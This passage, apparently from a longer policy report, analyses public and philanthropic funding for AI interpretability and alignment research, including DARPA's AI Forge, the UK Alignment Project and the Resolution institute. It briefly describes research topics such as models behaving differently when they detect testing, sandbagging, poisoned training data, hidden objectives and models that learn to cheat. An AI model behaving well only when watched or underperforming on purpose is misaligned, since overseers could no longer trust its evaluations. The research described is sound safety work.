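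How much this matters depends partly on how far open models trail closed ones. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026, it estimated that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

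The lag may be longer than four months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists later findings of a six-to-seven-month lag in cyber capabilities and a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But the post also notes that outside companies often host the open models for private tests and may run them badly, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

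The models on NDIF's own list lag further than that. The strongest one on its front page in mid-2026, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek R1, scores 142 in Epoch's table. That is level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed model from February 2025, while GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, scores 159. NDIF's strongest listed model was therefore about where the closed frontier had been more than a year earlier. Users can ask NDIF to load better open models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which scores 152. But the Kimi K2 models have about a trillion parameters, and at two bytes per parameter they would need nearly twice the memory of NDIF's largest machine, which could hold only a compressed version.

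Open models' lag on benchmarks does not show which findings about them also hold for closed models. No one has measured this directly, but the research described so far gives some indication.

Research groups can easily use methods developed elsewhere. The Bonn team, for example, used OpenAI's technique on other companies' models. A company's own staff could likewise use a method developed on NDIF, and they would need only the published paper.

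Mechanisms found in several independently trained models are also reasonably likely to operate in others. Features resembling the toxic persona exist in models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Alibaba, so other models trained on similar text probably have them too. But those models may not use the features, since a model can contain a familiar pattern without using it, as the LSTM did.

Facts about one model hardly carry over to others. Research on Llama could not have revealed that one of OpenAI's rewards favoured goblins, and a clean audit of DeepSeek R1 is no evidence that Claude is free of hidden objectives. If a behaviour appears only above some level of capability, outsiders can't study it until an open model reaches that level, months after the closed model that first showed it came into use. The research itself adds to the delay. An eight-month project that starts the day the best open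 model is released will, when it ends, describe a level of capability that closed models reached a year earlier, even on Epoch's shorter estimate.

Bau suggests putting closed models behind the same interface. Researchers using NDIF never receive the weights, so in principle a developer could host its model this way and let outsiders experiment on it. Bau proposes limiting how much data can leave the server, so that copying a very large model through the interface would take all users' combined bandwidth for many months or years. For example, a trillion-parameter model at two bytes per weight is 2,000 gigabytes. Under a hypothetical limit of 10 gigabytes a day for all users together, a thief would need 200 days to copy it, even using the entire allowance.

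This is a concrete proposal for the secure interface that Casper and colleagues called an open problem, but it only deals with bulk theft, not developers' other worries, such as leaked design secrets or an embarrassing finding. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say companies could adopt the system now and encourage them to do so, but all the models that NDIF advertised in 2026 were open-weight. The engineering seems further along than developers' willingness to adopt the system, and a research grant does little to change that willingness.

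### General public computing

Governments also fund computing power that researchers can use for any kind of AI work. The main US scheme is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which NSF has run as a pilot since 2024 with 13 federal agencies and 28 private contributors. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reports that the pilot has supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students. Researchers requested nearly 100 million GPU hours in the first year, according to *One Year In* by OpenMined, a non-profit partner in the scheme.

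Most of this has little to do with understanding AI systems. NSF's showcase of NAIRR projects includes a model that identifies farm pests, another that plans radiotherapy for cervical cancer, a study of how attackers could make coding assistants insert malicious code, and a test of whether AI systems can untie knots. It also includes NDIF, which uses NAIRR resources and is the only one of these five projects whose purpose is to look inside models.

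General computing can still do things that NDIF can't. Training many small models from scratch, as Fu and colleagues did, takes GPUs and control over the training data, whereas NDIF serves models that are already trained. But a researcher who has only an allocation of GPU hours and wants to study the inside of a 405-billion-parameter model has to split it across machines and make their experiment work with the pieces. NDIF does that engineering once for everybody.

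Other public services offer large models as tools. *ALCF launches first large-scale AI inference service for open science* (Collins, 2026) describes one at Argonne National Laboratory that helps scientists analyse large datasets. NSF has also awarded $75 million, much more than it has put into NDIF, to *Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science*, a project to build open models. This project is also mainly meant to help other sciences, but the Allen Institute for AI, which leads it, has a record of publishing training data along with its models. If it does so here, outsiders could search the training texts for the source of a behaviour, which the Bonn team could not do.

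California's plan, CalCompute, is at a much earlier stage. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 sets up a consortium to design a public computing cluster, preferably within the University of California, with a report due to the legislature by January 2027. The provision takes effect only if the legislature funds it. CalCompute's stated purposes are to support research that benefits the public and to widen access to computing, so whether it would support interpretability research depends on choices the consortium has yet to make.

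### NSF's budget

NDIF, the Illinois machines and much of NAIRR all depend on NSF, and the White House has twice proposed cutting NSF's budget by more than half. For the 2026 fiscal year it proposed cutting $4.9 billion, or 55.8%, while keeping funding for AI and quantum research level, according to Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025). NSF said in its request for that year that it would continue to support the NAIRR pilot. Congress rejected the cut and gave NSF $8.75 billion, 3% less than the year before, according to the university association AAU.

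In April 2026 the administration again proposed cutting NSF's budget, requesting $4 billion for 2027 (FABBS, *President's FY27 Budget Request Slashes Funding for Federal Science Agencies, Again*, 2026). *Trump Proposes Deep Research Cuts, New Icebreaker for NSF* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the cuts would affect research in every directorate and that the administration would expect to make far fewer awards. Congress sets the final figure and does not have to follow the request.

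NAIRR looks better protected than most programmes. According to OpenMined's *Two Years In*, NSF has offered $35 million for a permanent operations centre, and a draft federal bill also covers NAIRR. But NSF could maintain its AI spending without funding research into how AI works, for example by spending it all on pest detection and new materials.

NDIF's existing award is fairly safe from a bad budget year, because NSF had already committed more than two thirds of the money by August 2025. It isn't completely safe, since the government cancelled thousands of research grants that fiscal year. Funding is less certain after April 2028, when the award ends and NDIF will need new money to keep running and to buy machines that can hold the models in use by then. APS News' *Science Policy News from AIP* (2026) reports that NSF was making fewer awards in 2026 than in earlier years, even though Congress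 had kept its budget nearly level, and that the shortfall was especially large for new grants and competitive renewals.

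## Government grants tied to national security: AI Forge

NSF also helps run AI Forge, a programme that pays universities to study AI systems for national security reasons. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, leads the programme. The third partner is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models.

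The programme grew out of one sentence in America's AI Action Plan, the strategy that the Trump administration published in July 2025. The sentence, which DARPA's *AI Forge* reproduces in a footnote, recommended that the three agencies develop technology for interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. It set no budget or deadline. "AI control" is DARPA's term for techniques that keep a system doing what people intend, and "adversarial robustness" is the ability to keep working under deliberate attack. The idea was already circulating in Washington. A month earlier, *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) had called for research into how to understand and evaluate behaviour that emerges unexpectedly in AI systems.

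In January 2026, eight frontier AI companies met the chief AI officers of more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies at an AI Forge workshop. DARPA used their discussions to draw up 15 research problems, or "challenges", five for each of the three subjects. It published the list on 1 June and launched the programme with NSF and CAISI. The same day, DARPA issued a request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), which gave universities three weeks to describe what they could contribute.

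Nearly 130 universities replied, which DARPA takes as confirmation of an urgent nationwide demand for the programme. The replies are weak evidence of anything more than interest in new funding, because each was at most eight pages long and put the university in line for money.

### How a university wins an award

Universities first apply to join the programme's forum, which is meant to bring them together with companies and government agencies. They don't need an existing federal contract, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge*, a page from the company that runs the programme's online platform. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* counted 129 participating institutions in late August 2026 and describes the steps that follow:

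1. Riverside Research, the non-profit that handles the contracts, sends forum members a call for proposals.
2. A university submits an abstract of up to five pages, along with CVs and a letter of endorsement.
3. The AI Forge Governing Council invites some of the teams to Pitch Day, where they present their plans in person or by video.
4. The council chooses the winners, and Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each of them.
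5. The winners have 12 months to carry out the research.
6. They demonstrate their results to the council.

GovSignals does not name the council's members. It does list 13 government sponsors, and all but NSF and CAISI are military or intelligence bodies.

DARPA capped projects in the first cycle at $1.5 million each, including salaries and overhead. This was at the lower end of the range it had suggested in June, which was $750,000 to $3 million or more per project, with several awards a year. The first cycle had closed by late August, when GovSignals counted no active projects. Neither GovSignals nor DARPA appears to have named a winner by early October.

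Each university may submit only one abstract per cycle, on one challenge, though its staff can also join other universities' bids. This limits the council's workload, but if several groups on one campus want to apply, administrators must choose among them before any AI Forge reviewer has seen the ideas. The groups that lose can try again, since GovSignals expects a new call about every six months.

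Only US universities and military academies can take part, which rules out the national laboratories. Principal investigators must be US citizens or permanent residents. A researcher on a work visa can be a technical lead but not a principal investigator, even on a project built around their own method. Every foreign participant, including permanent residents, must submit a written justification and identity documents and be approved before the pitch phase. American computer science departments rely heavily on researchers from abroad, so these rules will exclude some capable leaders and slow down other teams.

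The rules on publishing are much more open. DARPA wants teams to release their work under a permissive licence such as Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use and modify the code, including in commercial products. It told universities unwilling to share their intellectual property not to respond.

DARPA also promises "frontier-scale compute and models". In the first cycle this means cloud computing and credits for using models, which applicants list separately from their main cost estimate. The credits could be worth a lot to a university group, but they may not provide the access that interpretability research needs, because model credits ordinarily pay only for black-box access to closed models. A team that wants to change a model's internal values can use its cloud allocation to run an open-weight model, much as it could on the National Deep Inference Fabric. Neither DARPA nor GovSignals says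 that companies will open up the internals of their closed models. Unless companies do, the teams will study causes inside different models from the ones the military buys.

### The interpretability challenges

DARPA aims for "operational interpretability", meaning explanations that the person in charge of a system can act on. Five of the original challenges came under this heading.

One goal of AI Forge is to find which internal mechanisms cause a model's decisions. DARPA wants testable claims about causes, like those Anthropic tested by replacing a model's internal representation of Texas with that of California, but for large models in demanding use. An operator should be able to predict how a mechanism will behave under stress and notice if it changes during use. DARPA says the same tools might also extract new scientific ideas from models trained on scientific data.

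Some failures appear only after a long series of steps, and DARPA wants methods for tracing them without access to the model's internals. Suppose an agent that plans deliveries misreads a fuel figure at step 12 and sends out trucks with too little fuel at step 300. An investigator has to find step 12 in the record and show that it caused the failure, for example by rerunning the agent from that point with the correct figure. Agents behave somewhat randomly, so a single successful rerun would prove little. If the trucks ran short in 40 of 50 reruns with the wrong figure and in 2 of 50 with the right one, that would be strong evidence. The records and the ability to rerun the system have to exist before the failure, which is why DARPA also asks for tools that monitor systems continuously.

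Another challenge is to automate explanation, which experts now do slowly by hand. DARPA wants explanations that suit different users and cover images, sound and sensor readings as well as text. An automated system could produce thousands of explanations that are fluent but wrong, like Claude's claim that it had carried the 1, so DARPA requires continuous checks on whether the explanations are true.

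For agents, researchers would have to explain a sequence of actions, including how the system set goals, made a plan, used tools and updated its memory. DARPA suggests looking for behavioural "fingerprints" of common failures and tracing odd behaviour to a particular part of training. OpenAI's staff did the latter when they traced the goblins to a reward.

The remaining challenge, which has little to do with interpretability, is how to judge an AI system's scientific results when its knowledge exceeds that of the experts. A computer can check a formal proof, but a promising hypothesis may take years to confirm. DARPA proposes combining expert opinion with automated judges and wants ways to test whether those judges are reliable.

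DARPA has since moved this problem to a new heading. Its second list, published on GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, has nine challenges instead of 15 and adds a fourth subject, AI assurance, which includes checking the scientific output of systems that surpass human experts. (The page also gives CAISI's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.) Interpretability now has two challenges instead of five, predicting failures as they emerge and establishing what caused them. Judging by the titles, DARPA merged more challenges than it dropped. Research on internal causes, long-run failures or agents could still fit under one of the two, but automated explanations for different users have no obvious place on the new list. GovSignals says the next schedule will come on 23 October.

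The original control challenges call for models that recognise their own uncertainty and ask for help, records of where each part of a system came from, closed environments that limit what an agent can do, ways to correct an agent while it is running, and tests that predict its performance in real use. The robustness challenges cover poisoned training data, attackers that adapt, groups of agents with one member under an attacker's control, systems that keep learning after release, and common benchmarks. Much of this is engineering, but some of it would add to what people know about AI systems. Testing, for example, has to account for agents that behave differently when they recognise a test, and for rare catastrophic failures that don't show up in an average score. Studying how a small number of planted files can change a model would add to knowledge of training as much as of security.

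### Does industry neglect these problems?

DARPA argues that these problems need public money because they have no immediate commercial payoff, so private industry underfunds them. But eight of the leading companies helped choose the problems, which raises the suspicion that the government will pay for research the companies would have done anyway.

The companies' part in choosing the research is not good evidence of whether they would have paid for it themselves. In the earlier example, a study costs 10 and is worth 4 to each of five developers. None of them would pay for it, but all five would suggest it if the government asked what to fund. They would also suggest a study worth 12 to each of them, because it is cheaper to let someone else pay. A company's recommendation therefore shows only that the work has some value to the company. DARPA also had a good reason to invite the companies,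 since few other people could tell it what the companies were already doing.

A better test of DARPA's claim is the research that developers already do, and the result varies by challenge. The claim is weakest for the study of causes inside models, on which Anthropic and OpenAI already have teams. Companies that sell agents also have an obvious interest in knowing why an agent went wrong and in stopping attackers from manipulating it. DARPA says only that such problems are not industry's primary focus, and its guide gives no figures for what companies spend on them.

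The claim is more convincing for problems that mainly affect buyers. A developer can inspect its own model's internals and training records, so it has less reason to invent methods that work without them. A military user of a closed model may have to rely on such methods. Few commercial customers need to stop an agent from carrying information between classification levels, or to protect a system that keeps learning while an enemy feeds it false data.

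DARPA's pitch to companies fits awkwardly with the premise that this research is neglected, because the benefits it describes are commercial. DARPA says AI Forge will strengthen their credibility in national security, let them help shape how AI systems are verified, and allow them to draw on the country's best university researchers. It also expects companies to invest in these lines of research once the programme has made them less risky. That implies a different problem from neglect, which is that companies can see the value of the work but think it too likely to fail. If so, a modest grant to test whether an approach works could be money well spent.

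The open licence provides another justification for the grants, even where companies are active. A developer that studies its own model may keep the results to itself, whereas AI Forge teams have to share theirs. A grant could therefore add to public knowledge even without increasing the total amount of research. It could also give companies free results and let them see who is producing them. DARPA warned universities that company representatives might read their June submissions after joining the forum. Since the programme also aims to increase the exchange of talent between universities and companies, some groups may lose staff through the forum.

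### What fits into twelve months

DARPA describes the research as fundamental, but the Department of War, the Pentagon's current name, funds other basic science for much longer. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Picks 20 University Teams for $150M MURI Awards*, 20 teams will share $150 million under the department's Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative. That is an average of $7.5 million each over five years, or $1.5 million a year. An AI Forge team can also receive up to $1.5 million in the first cycle, but that funding covers only one year.

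A year is enough for much of the research in this field. AISI's blue team spent 240 hours on its final audit, and a similar project, including preparation, could easily be done in a year. So could an attempt to adapt a method from a small model to a large one. Short awards also suit a field that changes quickly. A five-year plan written in 2021 would have been out of date by the end of 2022, after ChatGPT appeared.

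One of DARPA's goals, "a broadly applicable causal science of model behavior", is much too big for a one-year project, and nobody yet has a method that could be scaled up to achieve it. Long projects also train people, but a one-year award covers only about a fifth of a US doctorate, which takes about five years. The published steps end with the demonstration and don't mention renewal. A team can compete again, but DARPA revises its challenges every six months, so the list may change twice before a project is finished.

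The one-year term also affects who can apply. Teams must be largely complete when the award begins, and the principal investigator must give the project at least 20% of their time throughout. In June DARPA asked universities whether they had ever signed a subcontract with government terms within 30 days. A group already staffed and working on the problem can meet these conditions, while one that has to recruit could lose months. The established group is the safer choice, but it is also the most likely to have done some of the work without the grant, so the grant adds less new research.

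The final demonstration favours projects that produce a working tool. Finding out why a promising method fails is also useful, and Schmidt Sciences expressly welcomed such results, but they are harder to show to a council of sponsors. DARPA could partly correct for this by publishing what the unsuccessful projects found.

### Military needs and general understanding

Most of the interpretability challenges would matter just as much to a hospital or a bank. A method that finds the cause of a failure in a military planning agent should also work on a civilian one, and the open licence would let civilians use it. The military has a particularly strong reason to reject explanations that merely sound plausible, because DARPA expects these systems to make decisions with lives at stake, sometimes faster than people can supervise. By insisting on causes and verification, DARPA would raise the standard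 of evidence in a field where some widely used tools have done badly in tests.

The military purpose has more effect on which questions qualify. The Bonn team's search for the texts that produced a toxic persona might fit, because DARPA mentions tracing anomalous behaviour to its source in training. Fu and colleagues' study of number patterns would be much harder to fit in, because operators can use a system safely without knowing where those patterns come from. Fu's team would have to justify the study by its eventual use, and DARPA says it will measure interpretability methods on "mission-relevant benchmarks".

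However, a defence purpose may make the money more secure. NSF's own budget is under repeated threat, while the Department of War names AI Forge as one of its first areas of cooperation with NSF. If research on understanding AI has to compete for federal money, its supporters may accept a narrower set of questions in return for steadier funding.

### AI Forge beside the Genesis Mission

The government appears to have published only one total for AI Forge, $40 million. The figure comes from a Department of War announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*. The announcement does not specify how many years the sum covers or whether it includes computing. If it were all spent on awards at the first-cycle cap, it would fund 26 projects in three or four subjects. By comparison, DARPA's *Reimagining the future of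 artificial intelligence for national security* puts the agency's investment in an earlier AI campaign, begun in 2018, at more than $2 billion.

The Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, is much larger than AI Forge. According to NIST, the mission aims to use AI to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. In July 2026 the department selected the first 278 projects, with about $293 million available, MeriTalk reported. It had received around 5,000 submissions. Universities lead 168 of the projects. The largest project, on nuclear energy, will receive $60 million over three years, 1.5 times the total published funding for AI Forge.

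Genesis also pays for short projects, but it has a second stage for bigger ones. First-phase awards are $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months, according to UW–Madison News' *5 projects at UW–Madison aimed at transforming science and energy with AI* (2026). The department has since awarded $159 million to 12 second-phase projects, or about $13 million each, ExecutiveGov reports. This money may come out of the $293 million, so adding the two sums could count some of it twice. AI Forge's published process has no comparable second stage, although a team whose first year went well could clearly use one.

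The two programmes fund different kinds of research. Genesis projects use AI to find ways of separating rare-earth elements, run particle accelerators, design microchips and predict the structure of RNA. MeriTalk and ExecutiveGov describe no Genesis projects that study how the AI models themselves work.

Genesis will nevertheless need some of the answers that AI Forge is looking for. If a model proposes a new way to separate rare earths, chemists can test it in a laboratory. Other results will be harder to check, especially if the scientists on the project can't follow the model's reasoning. DARPA has put that problem on both of its lists, but work on it competes with work on every other challenge in the programme for a share of the $40 million.

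## Many small grants or one large institute: the UK Alignment Project and Resolution

AISI launched the Alignment Project, the largest British grant programme in this area, on 30 July 2025. It took applications from universities, non-profits and companies in any country, whereas AI Forge admits only US institutions. Unlike AI Forge, it did not pick its questions to suit military users.

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets the project two goals: to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and to design systems that don't attempt them. Explaining how models work is often a step towards these goals, though it is not a goal in itself. Researchers can more easily train a dangerous tendency out of a model if they know what caused it.

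The fund began with over £15 million. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2025), the first backers included Canadian and British public bodies, Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, which offered up to £5 million in computing credits. By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the increase, about a fifth of the whole fund. Microsoft joined at the same time, but neither announcement gives the size of its contribution or Anthropic's.

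### From 800 applications to 60 projects

The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101, and 60 projects in eight countries won grants, a success rate of about 7.5%. Grants ran from £50,000 to £1 million, and the £27 million total averages £450,000 per project. AISI doesn't specify whether that total includes the Amazon credits. If it does, the average in cash could be as low as £367,000.

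Applicants first sent an expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on what they would deliver and 200 on the budget. AISI's "research sponsors", the experts who would later advise the projects, judged these on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the strength of the team. A proposal had to pass on all five. Each shortlisted team then spent three or four weeks developing a full application with a sponsor. A separate panel reviewed the applications, and a selection board made the decisions. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that sponsors could not sit on the panel because they might favour applications they had helped to write.

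The first stage was fast. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* gave 10 September 2025 as the deadline and 17 September as the date for results. Ten reviewers working full time would each have had to assess 16 applications a day, although some applications presumably arrived early. In half an hour, a reader can spot a weak team or an irrelevant topic, but will find it much harder to recognise a good idea from an unfamiliar field, which is the kind of idea the project was trying to attract. Applicants rejected at this stage got no individual feedback. The later stages were slower. AISI planned to notify the winners by 19 November and announced them in February.

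The Alignment Project is push funding, but it pays monthly in arrears, after the team has reported on its milestones. A university can easily cover a month of salaries while it waits, but a two-person non-profit may struggle to. AISI offered advance payment only in exceptional cases. It recommended 4 to 6 months for projects it funded itself and 6 to 24 months for the project as a whole, so a grant could pay a doctoral student for only part of a degree.

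Besides money, teams could get cloud computing, credits for commercial models, and an AISI researcher to discuss problems with, typically in a monthly call. Companies could receive venture capital in return for shares. Model credits normally give only black-box access, as in AI Forge. AISI's *The Alignment Project* does not list white-box access to closed models among the benefits, even though two of the leading developers are backers.

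AISI has also run smaller schemes. AISI's *Grants* lists 20 projects on the risks that AI poses to systems such as financial markets and energy grids, and a Challenge Fund with grants of £50,000 to £200,000. The Challenge Fund asks for research that would not happen without the grant. The Alignment Project asked applicants to explain why they needed its help in their 200-word budget statement. The answers are weak evidence of need, because anyone who wants the money has a reason to say it is essential.

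### What the projects study

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford University are studying why training produces one model rather than another. Many different settings of a network's weights can fit the training data about equally well, and it is hard to predict which one today's optimisers, the algorithms that adjust the weights, will reach. Silverstein and a colleague developed an alternative optimiser, Energy Conserving Descent, whose behaviour is meant to follow a known probability distribution. For example, one setting might make a model honest, while another that scores just as well in training makes it flatter its users. A researcher who knew that training would reach the honest one 80% of the time could look for a change that raised the figure to 95%. The Stanford team will test whether the method works at a meaningful scale and whether researchers who can predict the outcome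 of training can also steer it.

Few others seem to fund research into how training produces behaviour. But developers train their models with other optimisers, so a successful result would show how to build a more predictable model and might reveal little about the models already in use.

At the ELLIS Institute in Germany, Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping are investigating whether models can tell that they are being tested. A model that behaves well only when tested would make most safety evaluations unreliable. According to ELLIS Institute (2026), the grant will pay five researchers to work on this full time for two years, so AISI was evidently flexible about its guidance on length. Anthropic has looked for the same thing inside Claude Opus 4.6, but it was auditing its own product. An independent group has less to lose by publishing an unflattering answer.

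Two smaller grants went to researchers at Amii, an AI institute in Canada. Each is worth $165,000, presumably Canadian, for one year with an option for a second (Amii, 2026). Bei Jiang will adapt statistical methods from other fields that deal with rare events to estimate how often a language model fails in ways that ordinary testing misses. Linglong Kong will test whether continual retraining can correct "emergent misalignment". Amii uses the term for models that learn to cheat or drift from their purpose over time. This is broader than the effect OpenAI and the Bonn team studied, which results from narrow training on bad examples. Kong's project also aims more to fix the problem than to explain it.

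Much of the portfolio has little to do with explaining existing models. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is designing a new system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. A group led by economists at Yale and MIT is working out what rules and incentives should apply to AI systems, including what they should be made to forget. These may be good projects, but counting the full £27 million would overstate spending on research into how frontier models work.

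Published results are only beginning to appear. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (September 2026) acknowledges grants from both the Alignment Project and the American foundation Coefficient Giving. In alignment midtraining, a developer adds a stage between the initial training on large amounts of text and the later training with rewards, and trains the model on documents about how an AI system should behave. In March, OpenAI had published its own study of how far the effects spread, so this is a case of outsiders checking a technique that developers are exploring. The joint funding makes it harder to judge whether the research depended on the Alignment Project's grant, because either funder might have paid for all of it.

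### The missing second round

In February 2026 AISI and the government both said a second round would open that summer. The project's website now says, without giving a reason, that AISI is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

One possible explanation for the decision is a lack of money. The website also says that the first round awarded over £27 million, which is everything the coalition had announced, so a second round would have needed new contributions. Another possible explanation is AISI's loss of Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist when the project began, who now helps to lead Resolution, a new research institute in the same field. Neither is proven, and the reason may be more mundane, such as a reorganisation of AISI's grants.

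Whatever the reason, the change wastes some work. AISI's staff had spent weeks improving 101 proposals and funded 60. The other 41 teams had been told they could revise their applications for a later round, but there is now no round for these proposals, which experts had thought worth developing. The change also affects the 60 winners, because a promising result from one year of work often needs a second grant before it is useful.

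### When AI companies pay for the research

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon all sell AI systems or access to them, and all helped fund research that might show such systems to be unsafe. The worry is that they could steer the money away from projects that might embarrass them.

OpenAI probably didn't influence which projects the Alignment Project funded. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI says that its grant did not influence the selection process and only increased the number of already vetted projects that the fund could support. The dates fit this account, since OpenAI announced its contribution in February, months after the expert review was due to finish. Another organisation, Renaissance Philanthropy, helps to administer the grant.

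Anthropic's position is less clear, because it was a backer from the start. Under the application guidance, each funder in the coalition "may review and score applications according to their own criteria". Read literally, this allows a company to mark down a project that threatens its interests, even after the independent panel has approved it. A project rejected this way could still find another backer in the coalition, but it might also go unfunded. There is no evidence that Anthropic or any other company did this, but the published rules would have permitted it and don't require funders to disclose their scores.

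AISI said it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage onwards. Individual advisers can have such conflicts, as well as companies. AISI's website lists Bengio among the expert advisers guiding the project, and LawZero, which he founded, is one of the winners. Another adviser is a visiting scientist at Google DeepMind. Bengio may have had no part in the decision, and in a field this small almost every qualified adviser has a stake in somebody's application. Excluding all of them would leave a board that knew less about the subject. Publishing a list of who withdrew from which decisions would be an easy way to reassure people.

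Companies could also influence research without rejecting any proposals. AISI told applicants that publication restrictions would depend on the funding source and the type of project, and that they should check with the funder before releasing results. AISI's *How to apply* adds that other funders may set different terms from the government's. Researchers in the same programme might therefore have different freedom to publish, depending on whether their grant came from the government or a company. For research whose value depends on others being able to read it, a uniform right to publish, perhaps after a short delay to fix security holes, would have been a much stronger safeguard than anything in the selection process.

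AISI also has a conflict of interest, since it tests the same companies' models. It advertises "priority access to top models", which a company could presumably withdraw. Taking £5.6 million from OpenAI for a fund that AISI leads gives it one more reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. I would call this conflict mild, because the money pays for outside research and not for AISI's testers, but a foundation with no testing role wouldn't have it.

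There is also a good economic argument for taking the companies' money. The study described earlier costs 10 and is worth 4 to each of five developers, so none of them will pay for it alone. If each puts 2 into a common fund, the study goes ahead and every developer gains 2. A government-led pool is a reasonable way to arrange this because it saves the companies from negotiating with one another. OpenAI gives a similar reason for its grant, saying that independent teams can explore ideas that don't fit any one company's plans, and that such work would be especially valuable if today's dominant methods stop working.

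In the same announcement, OpenAI says that frontier companies are uniquely placed to do alignment research that requires access to frontier models, which is true largely because they control that access. For a team trying to explain what happens inside a closed model, permission to run experiments on it could be more useful than a share of £5.6 million.

### One institute with $160 million

Resolution, the institute that Irving helps to lead, started in June 2026 and announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving in July. The grant is more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project, which comes to about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own contribution. It would pay for about 265 grants of the Alignment Project's average size. Coefficient Giving's chief executive called it the foundation's biggest grant for technical AI safety so far, according to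 Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026).

Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that Coefficient Giving has committed $108 million, and that the remaining $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. The process took six weeks from first conversation to confirmed grant. Resolution will spend the money on researchers, computing for small and medium-sized experiments, and AI systems that do part of the theoretical work. It rules out large training runs. It also has a small budget for grants to other groups.

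Resolution aims to find alignment methods that deserve more confidence than current ones, or to find out why that is hard. Some of this work should improve understanding of how models work. Resolution has merged with Timaeus, a non-profit that studies how structure develops inside models during training, and was approaching 30 staff within a few months of its launch, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*. Like the Alignment Project, though, it puts alignment first and spends money on understanding models where that helps with alignment.

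The condition on the $52 million would stop Coefficient Giving from paying for staff that Resolution can't find or computers it doesn't need. But Coefficient Giving could still end up funding an institute that grows quickly and learns nothing, because hiring and computing measure only growth. Tying the money to findings might lead Resolution to choose safe questions, even though a good reason to fund theory through an institute is to let people work on problems that may take years to produce results.

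Resolution currently takes no money from AI companies, but foundations are not wholly separate from the industry. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that a further $40 billion a year in funding depends on two stock market listings. Resolution's announcement raises the possibility that much more philanthropic money will soon reach AI safety non-profits generally, through the OpenAI Foundation and after Anthropic goes public. Such donors may be sincere about safety, but they would still be funding research into companies whose share prices determine how much they can give.

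### Sixty teams or one

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that Watney co-founded, makes a general case for large grants in its X-Labs proposal. It wants the US government to give research organisations substantial, flexible funding for several years at a time. Most federal science grants currently go to individual professors for particular projects. Some research needs engineers and scientists to work together full time, and university departments are badly suited to that because they rely heavily on students and short contracts.

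Research on large models often fits this description. The National Deep Inference Fabric took years of engineering that no single interpretability paper would have justified. A team with a one-year grant may lose its best engineer in month ten, when they start looking for their next job. The team also has little reason to build software that wouldn't be useful until year three. Sixty teams might each write a rough version of the same tool.

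Large grants also reduce the time researchers spend on applications. If each of the 800 expressions of interest took three days to write and each of the 101 full applications took ten (both durations are invented), the total would be about 3,400 working days, or more than 15 years of one researcher's time, most of it spent on unsuccessful proposals. Coefficient Giving and Resolution needed six weeks, but that speed came from skipping a competition, so nobody else got the chance to argue that they could make better use of the $160 million.

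The main argument for small grants is that nobody knows which approach will work. If each of 60 projects has a 5% chance of an important result, and the chances are independent, there is a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. Now suppose all 60 rely on the same assumption, which has a 50% chance of being right. If it is right, each project has a 10% chance, and if it is wrong, they all fail. Each project still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to about 50%. Mathematicians, economists and cognitive scientists in eight countries are less likely to share a mistaken assumption than colleagues who chose to join the same institute. Resolution plans to spread its money over several lines of research, which should help, but the same leaders will choose all of them.

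That calculation assumes that a small grant is enough to produce an important result. If a problem needs 20 people for three years, each of the 60 projects has almost no chance of solving it, and neither does the whole programme. Funding many different projects is most valuable for questions that a few people can settle, such as whether a new optimiser behaves predictably or whether a model detects that it is being tested. AISI's sandbagging game, for example, needed two teams of three or four people. Explaining most of the computation in a frontier model seems to need a larger team, and even the companies' own interpretability teams are a long way from doing it.

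A funder also loses very little when a small grant fails, and can let a £450,000 project end. Closing an institute means dismissing its staff and admitting to a $160 million mistake, so the funder may keep paying for longer than it should. Resolution says it wants a culture that celebrates negative results. That is the right intention, but it is difficult to follow when the negative result concerns the institute's central idea.

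An institute isn't necessarily stable either. Resolution has one funder and plans to grow. If each employee cost $500,000 a year including computing (another invented figure), the guaranteed $108 million would last about seven years with 30 employees but only a little over two with 100.

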